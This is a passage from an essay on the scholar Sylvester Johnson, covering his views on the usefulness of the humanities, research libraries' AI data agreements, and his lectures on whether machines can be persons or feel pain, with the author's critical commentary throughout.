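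"Democracy" is also too strong a word for a system of payments. Shareholders own a company together, but few people would call it a democracy for that reason. Johnson's 2026 proposal that communities should be able to interrupt an AI system is closer to the ordinary meaning, because it would give people a say even if they had nothing to sell.

### Should the humanities solve problems?

Johnson's program assumes the humanities should be useful. Stanley Fish, a literary scholar and law professor, is the best-known opponent of that assumption. Prusak's *Stanley Fish on the Humanities* (2008) quotes his view that the humanities "are their own good". Ten years later, Fish returned to the subject in a Chronicle of Higher Education essay, which Picciano's *Stanley Fish* excerpts at length.

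Fish called justifying the humanities "not only an impossible task but an unworthy one". He argued that anyone who offers a justification admits that the humanities have no independent value. He acknowledged that this position doesn't help with funding. Asked how to sell the humanities on his terms, he said "we can't", and he placed what little hope he had in senior administrators willing to fight for them. At the time, the University of Wisconsin at Stevens Point was proposing to drop 13 majors, including history, English and philosophy.

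Fish was even harsher about the digital humanities, which he called "fool's gold". A computer can find patterns in texts that no reader would notice, but Fish saw no legitimate way to get from a pattern to an interpretation. He compared the patterns to puffs of smoke on a distant ridge. An observer can't learn whether the smoke is a signal by looking harder at it, and needs some other reason to think that someone is sending one.

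This criticism applies to Johnson's own text-reading project at Northwestern, but it isn't a serious objection. The project's users already knew that people had written the texts and meant something by them, and they still had to interpret the texts themselves.

Johnson did not name Fish in the interview, but he responded to Fish's position. He agreed that all learning has inherent value, but said knowledge should ultimately exist for the sake of people. He called the claim that humanities education "should not solve problems" partly a product of power and privilege. As evidence, he cited the history of gender and sexuality studies and critical ethnic studies, which grew out of concern about suffering and disparity and which a "traditional" definition of the humanities easily leaves out.

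Johnson has the stronger argument about value. Something can be both good in itself and useful, as health is, so saying the humanities are useful does not imply that only their usefulness matters. His remark about privilege is less persuasive, because an idea may suit privileged people and still be true. But the newer disciplines are good counterexamples to any definition of the humanities that excludes solving problems.

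Fish's practical worry still applies, since a university that funds the humanities because they help govern technology has no obvious reason to keep funding the study of Byzantine art. Johnson thought the opposite policy would never "save the humanities" either. He predicted that technology would create high demand for humanists as leaders in government and business, although his own company later found in a survey that firms were closing their ethics departments.

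### Libraries as tenants

Finally, Kennedy asked what research libraries should do. Johnson began by saying that only humans had produced knowledge until then, but that AI systems would soon produce research insights too. He predicted that managing them would be one of the hardest challenges of the coming years.

AI systems now produce such knowledge in large amounts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked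 in Lean* (2026).

Papers like these create the kind of work Johnson expected. A cataloger has to decide whom to list as the author. Readers need to know which results still stand, since OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error. Someone also has to preserve the proof code and software that can run it.

Johnson also warned libraries against becoming "tenants" of a few "data landlords", companies that charge for storage, access and analysis. Suppose a library scans a collection of letters, keeps the scans on a company's servers and rents the company's software to search them. The library pays every year for access to its own collection, while the company may profit from what it learns. Johnson wanted libraries to help create the value that comes from their collections and keep it for the public. Otherwise, he said, they would go bankrupt. The big research libraries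 have not gone bankrupt, and he did not explain how libraries would pay for the alternative.

Libraries have so far done more to set conditions on the use of their collections than to build anything. The Association of Research Libraries issued principles for the ethical and transparent use of AI in April 2024. Its members have been slower to put such principles into practice. Its report *Tracking the AI Evolution in Research Libraries* describes gaps in governance and uneven staff readiness, based on a January 2026 poll.

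The most specific step is the *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026), which the University of Virginia Library coordinates. It distinguishes two ways an AI company might use a collection of letters. In retrieval, the system looks up a letter when someone asks a question, so it can show the source, and the library can later remove the letter. In general training, the letters change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and current methods cannot take the letters back out. Signatories prefer retrieval. They agree to negotiate digitization funding separately from permission to train, and to start from a presumption against broad commercial training when they cannot keep meaningful control.

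The University of Virginia Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice* lists twelve founding signatories, including Northwestern, where Johnson now teaches. Leo Lo, Virginia's university librarian, told a Chinese news site that more than 20 institutions had joined by November 2026 (Zhao, *“AI答案经济”来临，图书馆如何守住知识的可信度？*, 2026). Lo explained that Indigenous communities had entrusted some materials to the university, and that if they later asked the library to withdraw them, it could not fully comply once a company had trained a model on them.

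The statement is voluntary and lapses in April 2027 unless members renew it. Members tell each other about the requests they receive, but not about prices, and each can accept any offer. A company that one library turns away can approach another. The arrangement protects collections better than it helps libraries bargain for a share of the value.

Library groups' position on published books helps AI companies. According to the Association of Research Libraries' *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026), the Library Copyright Alliance, to which the association belongs, considers training on copyrighted works to be fair use, which American law allows without permission or payment. In October the alliance joined a brief defending fair use in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the association's *ARL Weekly News Roundup (Friday, October 30, 2026)* (2026).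 Libraries defend fair use because researchers need it to study texts by computer. But this position is hard to reconcile with will.i.am's plan, since a company that needs no permission has little reason to pay.

Oxford's Bodleian Library is among the research institutions that shared $50 million from OpenAI in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Oxford had announced that OpenAI would help digitize texts, but did not explicitly mention that the company would train models on them. Internal documents later showed that OpenAI had done so, according to The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026), which cited The Guardian. Oxford denied hiding this. It said the material was modest in scale and out of copyright, and that the library would publish the scans openly.

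In September 2026 Oxford also began a project much closer to Johnson's advice. Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a plan to train a language model on the university's digitized collections, using Oxford's own computers, and to publish the model, code and data for other institutions. The team also plans to test how well AI does humanities work such as transcribing manuscripts. The project has one year of funding and no results yet.

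A larger American project covers 19 million digitized books held by HathiTrust, a nonprofit that research libraries created. With a grant from the Mellon Foundation, HathiTrust and its partners will build noncommercial AI tools for searching and studying the books, and will supply text for specialized language models, as Vautour reported in *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* (2026). The grant is $5 million over five years, a tenth of what OpenAI gave research institutions in 2025.

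## Lectures on whether machines can be persons

In the libraries interview, Johnson treated intelligent machines as property that a few companies use to make decisions about people. In lectures for religion and philosophy departments, he has asked whether a machine could be a person, meaning someone with moral or legal standing. He gave his best-documented answer in "Will Intelligent Machines Become Human? Religion, Technology, and the Digital Future of Humanity", an online lecture at Lafayette College on April 21, 2021. The college's news report by Katsipoutis-Varkanis quotes his argument directly but paraphrases most of his examples, so any errors in them may be the reporter's.

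### Fetishism and the Atlantic trade

Johnson traced the question to the fifteenth century, when Europeans began trading on the African coast, first for goods and soon for people. Europeans claimed that African merchants believed lifeless objects could behave like people, and this supposed belief became known as fetishism. Over 400 years, Johnson said, the claim grew into an influential theory that "functioned to justify slavery and violence". The theory presented Africans and other non-Europeans as intellectually inferior because they supposedly could not tell objects from people.

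William Pietz reconstructed much of this history in his essays *The Problem of the Fetish* (1985–1988). Portuguese sailors applied *feitiço*, their word for a charm or witchcraft, to objects that West Africans wore or swore oaths on. Pietz argued that the theory of fetishism came out of trade, where the two sides valued objects differently. European merchants who received gold for a few beads could conclude that Africans did not understand what things were worth. Yet the same merchants often relied on oaths sworn on a fetish to seal deals.

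Willem Bosman, a Dutch merchant, reported in 1704 that people at Whydah, in present-day Benin, would make a god of the first thing they met on leaving the house. The French writer Charles de Brosses drew on such reports when he coined the word "fetishism" in 1760 and described it as the earliest stage of religion. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel later used the idea in lectures that placed Africa outside history.

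The theory of fetishism did not start the slave trade. Portuguese ships were carrying captives from West Africa in the 1440s, when the justification was that the captives were not Christians. Johnson's claim is consistent with this, since he said only that fetishism served to justify slavery. The accusation of fetishism was hypocritical, because slaveholders' own laws treated people as property.

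Johnson told the Lafayette audience that the question of how things relate to people was coming back "with a vengeance". He had explained why six years earlier in *Giving up the Ghost?* (Johnson, 2015). Colonial elites had derided peoples of West-Central Africa and the Americas for treating things as if they were persons, he wrote, but now millions of iPhone users talked to Siri every day, Microsoft's assistant claimed to be "thinking", and some cars would brake or steer against the driver's wishes. He considered it increasingly implausible that only humans can think or that things cannot act.

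The comparison exposes a double standard, since nobody calls iPhone users an inferior race for thanking Siri. But it is little evidence that Siri is a person, because a belief mocked for racist reasons can still be false. Europeans may also have misunderstood what they were mocking. In the Kongo region, people who addressed a ritual object called an *nkisi* were generally addressing a spirit inside it, so they were not mistaking a piece of wood for a person.

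### Sophia, the self-driving car and the Dallas robot

In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had given "citizenship" to Sophia, a talking robot made by Hanson Robotics. It was never clear what rights or duties came with this status. According to Katsipoutis-Varkanis, the move was part of an effort to shift the country's economy away from oil, and it troubled many people because Saudi Arabia denies citizenship to much of its immigrant workforce. The episode is poor evidence that the robot was becoming more like a person, but it shows that a government can use the language of personhood for publicity, which supports Johnson's view that such decisions are political.

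The college's account of the self-driving car example needs correcting. Google, whose car project became Waymo in December 2016, had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration how to apply safety standards that mention a "driver" to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency replied in a letter of February 4, 2016 that the driver could be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". In the college's account, Waymo won approval that year for its cars to count as drivers of record, so that it could sell them.

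The agency therefore called the software a driver but explicitly declined to call it a someone. In the letter, it did not approve the car for sale, and it noted that some standards would still be a problem, such as the one requiring a brake that the driver operates by foot.

Johnson also mentioned Google Duplex, which books restaurant tables by telephone, and Project Debater, an IBM system that debates people. The college's report calls them virtually impossible for an untrained ear to tell from humans. But Google told The New York Times in 2019 that people placed about a quarter of Duplex's calls and stepped into some of the automated ones.

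The examples of danger were a missile that can pursue its target after a person launches it, and the robot with which Dallas police killed the gunman Micah Johnson in 2016. The missile makes some choices in flight. The Dallas robot was a bomb-disposal machine that officers loaded with explosives and drove by remote control. Officers also chose the target and set off the charge, so the case has no bearing on whether a machine is a person, though it raises questions about police use of force.

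### The argument from Claudia Mitchell's arm

Johnson's main argument concerns people who are already part machine. According to the Lafayette Humanities Center, he thinks society will have to decide whether augmented people can lose their humanness before it has to decide whether machines can gain it. His example was Claudia Mitchell, who lost an arm in a motorcycle accident and became the first woman with a bionic arm that she controls by thought. He reasoned roughly as follows:

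1. Mitchell is fully human, and having a machine for an arm does not change that.
2. The arm is a machine that exchanges signals with her living cells.
3. Machines therefore already take part in human subjectivity, the experience of being someone.
4. Since machine parts do not stop Mitchell from being human, being a machine cannot automatically rule out being human. People will have to decide where the boundary lies.

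Johnson then asked whether this means machines will literally become human. He answered, "Perhaps. The question is ultimately a political one."

The second step is only loosely true. Todd Kuiken and colleagues described Mitchell's case in The Lancet in 2007. Surgeons moved the nerves that had served her missing arm into muscles in her chest. When she tries to close her hand, part of a chest muscle contracts, electrodes on her skin detect the electrical activity, and a computer converts it into commands for the arm's motors. The surgeons also redirected nerves to a patch of skin on her chest, so she felt a touch there as a touch on the missing hand. The sense of touch she regained came from her own nerves and skin.

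The third step is the weakest, because "take part in" can mean either contributing to an experience or having one. Mitchell's arm contributes to her experience, as a cane contributes to a blind person's experience of a street, but it doesn't follow that the arm has any experience of its own. A part need not share the status of the whole. Her original arm was part of a person without being a person, and being made of metal doesn't make its replacement any more of one.

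The argument shows only that a person's parts need not be made of living tissue. A stronger version would replace the brain instead of the arm. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined chips replacing a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly the same job as the neuron it replaced. The person would go on talking and behaving as before. Chalmers found it implausible that her experience could fade while she sincerely reported that nothing had changed, and concluded that the silicon brain would probably be conscious.

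If Chalmers is right, a machine that reproduced the organization of a brain in fine detail would have experiences. Neither Mitchell's arm nor Siri does this, so his conclusion does not apply to them.

In his 2016 essay for Sacred Matters, Johnson had made the related argument that information is a physical pattern, not something immaterial. On a conventional hard drive, a photo is an arrangement of magnetic particles. In DNA, the instructions for eye color are an arrangement of chemical units. When a child learns the word "cup", brain cells grow connections that link the sound to the object. Engineers have also stored films and books in DNA, so Johnson saw no deep divide between information in machines and information in living things.

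This is a good argument against the view that knowledge must be immaterial, but it leaves out the difference between storing information, as DNA does when it encodes a film, and understanding it.

The essay also creates a problem for people who hope to live on as machines. Johnson discussed Bina48, a robot loaded with data about Bina Aspen's memories and speech. The project is based on the assumption that a person is essentially an informational pattern, which could run in a machine. But Johnson pointed out that uploading a photo creates a second file and leaves the original on the phone. By the same reasoning, a perfect upload of Aspen would be a copy, and Aspen herself would still die. In *From Bodily Resurrection to Spiritual Machines*, Johnson asked whether people really are informational patterns and whether that idea merely repeats the old division of soul from body, but he left both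 questions open.

### Can politics decide who is a person?

Johnson compared the question of whether machines can be human to voting and marriage equality, which societies have to settle even though people disagree. He said it will be decided by money, a seizure of power, or accountability to the people "who have the most to lose". He wanted accountability, and cited it as a reason for what he called humanistic leadership.

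He is right about legal status. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and companies have had legal personality for much longer. A legislature could do the same for a robot, but it couldn't make the robot feel anything, just as American law couldn't stop enslaved people from suffering by classing them as property. Whether a machine has experience is a question of fact, so a vote on it could be wrong, even if nobody knows how to answer the question.

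Some philosophers think a machine could qualify for political standing without having experience. MINT Lab's *Arthur F. & Barbara G. Gianelli Annual Lecture* summarizes a 2025 talk by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who considered whether future AI systems without consciousness might meet John Rawls's criteria for a person. For Rawls, a person is someone who can take part in a fair system of cooperation, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. If Lazar's suggestion is right, Johnson could defend a political boundary without showing that machines have an inner life, but he would have to give up the claim about subjectivity, and the example of the arm would no longer support his argument.

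Society could also avoid part of the problem. Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, argued in a talk at Harvey Mudd College (2024) that people should, as far as possible, avoid creating AI systems of unclear moral status. Johnson said that disagreement does not excuse anyone from answering the question. Declining to build such systems would be both an answer and a political decision.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk reject the idea of robot rights in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). Like Johnson, they oppose the view that the mind merely happens to occupy a body. They conclude that robots are artifacts through which people live and act, and so are not the kind of thing anyone could grant or deny rights. On their view, Mitchell's arm matters because of its importance to her. They also think the debate distracts from harm that machines already do to people,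 including biased decisions, loss of privacy and the exploitation of low-paid workers who label data.

Johnson could reply that slaveholders were also certain about who could not have rights. That is a reason to look for evidence before ruling machines out. But enslaved people had human bodies, described their suffering and rebelled against it, so the evidence was there for anyone willing to accept it. A chatbot that has learned from human writing can describe suffering whether or not it feels any, so its testimony is much weaker evidence.

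A better reply starts from human welfare, as Birhane and van Dijk want. Protecting Mitchell means deciding whether someone who breaks her arm on purpose has damaged property or attacked her body. Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas around 2020, leaving more than 350 users with eye implants that might be impossible to repair. No one disputed that those users were human, but a company controlled part of their bodies. Governments can decide what such companies owe their users without first deciding whether machines are persons. This is probably the most useful form of Johnson's argument, and it will matter more if his 30-year forecast of much more enhanced humans comes true.

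The 2021 Lafayette College abstract also listed military "super-soldiers" as a topic. Such soldiers raise the same problem more severely, because an army might claim authority over the machinery in a soldier's body, and the soldier might have to give up that machinery to leave the service.

### Robot pain and Ibn Rushd

On February 13, 2023, Johnson lectured at the College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts on whether robots can feel pain. The best written account of the lecture is a student newspaper article, *Dr. Sylvester A. Johnson Delivers Lecture on Robotic Feeling* (Muniz, 2023). Johnson approached the question through the distinction between sensing and knowing made by Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century philosopher from Muslim Spain whom Europeans called Averroës.

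Ibn Rushd explained the distinction in his *Long Commentary on the De Anima of Aristotle*, which Richard C. Taylor translated into English in 2009. Someone who looks at a triangle on a page senses one particular triangle, with its own size and color. The person can still imagine it with closed eyes. Sensing and imagining both use the body. Knowing what a triangle is goes further, because it applies to every triangle.

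Ibn Rushd thought a body could receive only particular things, since anything in a body has a particular size and place. He concluded that whatever receives universal ideas is "neither a body nor a power in a body", the phrase Johnson quoted at Holy Cross. He also concluded that all people share one such intellect. Each person's brain supplies it with images and dies with the person.

On this theory, a computer chip could not know anything by itself, but neither could a brain, so the theory gives no special reason to exclude machines from knowledge. Thomas Aquinas objected in 1270 that it made a person like a wall that someone looks at, which supplies the color but does not see it.

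Johnson seems to have used the distinction differently. Muniz reports that he described sensing as the nervous system's response to light bouncing off an object, and knowing as experiencing the object. He said that a person can experience a beach without being there, and that post-traumatic stress disorder can make someone experience an event that is over. Ibn Rushd would have assigned both examples to imagination and memory, which are bodily powers. Johnson may have been revising Ibn Rushd's theory of the intellect deliberately, since the flyer for the earlier version of the lecture at Clarkson University advertised a challenge to it. The student article may also have shortened a longer explanation.

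The distinction between reasoning and sensing weakens one of Johnson's examples. He cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that learned strategies for the board game Go that take people years to master, and asked whether thinking and reasoning are exclusive to humans and other animals. AlphaGo is good evidence that machines can do something like reasoning, but pain is a kind of sensing, so skill at Go is no evidence that a machine can feel pain.

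His other example was Nathan Copeland, a paralyzed man who controls a robot hand through a brain implant and felt Barack Obama shake it. The phrase "machines and human cells are communicating" describes Copeland's case much better than Mitchell's. Sensors in the hand measure pressure, a computer converts the readings into electrical pulses, and electrodes send the pulses to the part of Copeland's brain that handles touch. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh found in 2021 that this feedback roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects.

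Copeland's case also shows where the feeling takes place. If the hand were disconnected from him, it would be like Aquinas's wall. If someone squeezed it, the sensors would produce the same readings, but Copeland would feel nothing, and there is no reason to think the hand would.

Johnson also discussed whose pain people believe. He described a doctor who developed gynecological treatments by experimenting on enslaved Black women, assuming they felt less pain than white women. The description fits J. Marion Sims, who operated repeatedly on enslaved women in Alabama in the 1840s without anesthesia. Such beliefs have lasted among medical trainees. Kelly Hoffman and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Pain Assessment and Treatment Recommendations* (2016), surveyed 222 white medical students and residents. About half thought at least one false claim about biological differences between Black and white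 people was at least possibly true, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who accepted more of these claims rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's.

This supports Johnson's point that power affects whose pain counts. He also said that no objective measure of pain exists, which makes it easier to ignore someone's pain and harder to detect a machine's. But doctors who underestimated Black patients' pain should have known better, because those patients had the same kind of nervous system as they did. Doubting a robot's pain is not the same mistake, because a robot has no such nervous system.

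Johnson ended by suggesting that "it is perhaps, the nature of things to feel". Panpsychism is the view that some form of experience exists throughout nature. If it is true, both robots and stones feel something, but philosophers would still have to explain which arrangements of matter can suffer. People who think consciousness is basic to reality can also be hostile to claims about AI. The Comparison Project's *Immortality through AI?* (2023) summarizes a lecture by Muhammad Faruque, who drew on Islamic philosophers to argue that consciousness is the "bedrock of reality". He used this idea to criticize the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others who hope to overcome human limits with machines.

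### Later appearances and the planned book

Johnson lectured on the subject in July 2024 at the Chautauqua Institution, a summer center for lectures and the arts in New York State, as part of an interfaith series on religion's connections with science, technology and AI. The preview in The Chautauquan Daily covers his career and his planned book but not the lecture's argument. It also mentions Future Humans, Human Futures, a program of research institutes and symposia on technology, ethics and religion that he led with funding from the Henry Luce Foundation.

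That October he spoke with Sharday Mosurinjohn, a scholar of religion, at Union Theological Seminary, where he had studied. Columbia University's announcement, *American Religion is...Human* (2024), describes the event as an attempt to move beyond treating AI as either a utopia or a disaster.

On December 12, 2024, the podcast Religion & (2024) released an episode in which three scholars of religion interviewed Johnson about the future of the humanities, surveillance and AI. The audio is online, but the description doesn't include any arguments. The hosts' reading list, IU Indianapolis' *Religion & Future Humans Teaching Resources* (2024), has far more on race, religion and the FBI than on AI. Johnson had co-edited a book on the FBI and religion, so surveillance is a natural link between these subjects.

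The title of Johnson's planned book, *Do Robots Have Souls?*, was still tentative in July 2024. The biography for the December podcast lists two books he had written alone, but not this one. Northwestern has announced a lecture with the same title for January 2027, which suggests he is still working on the subject but doesn't mean the book is finished.
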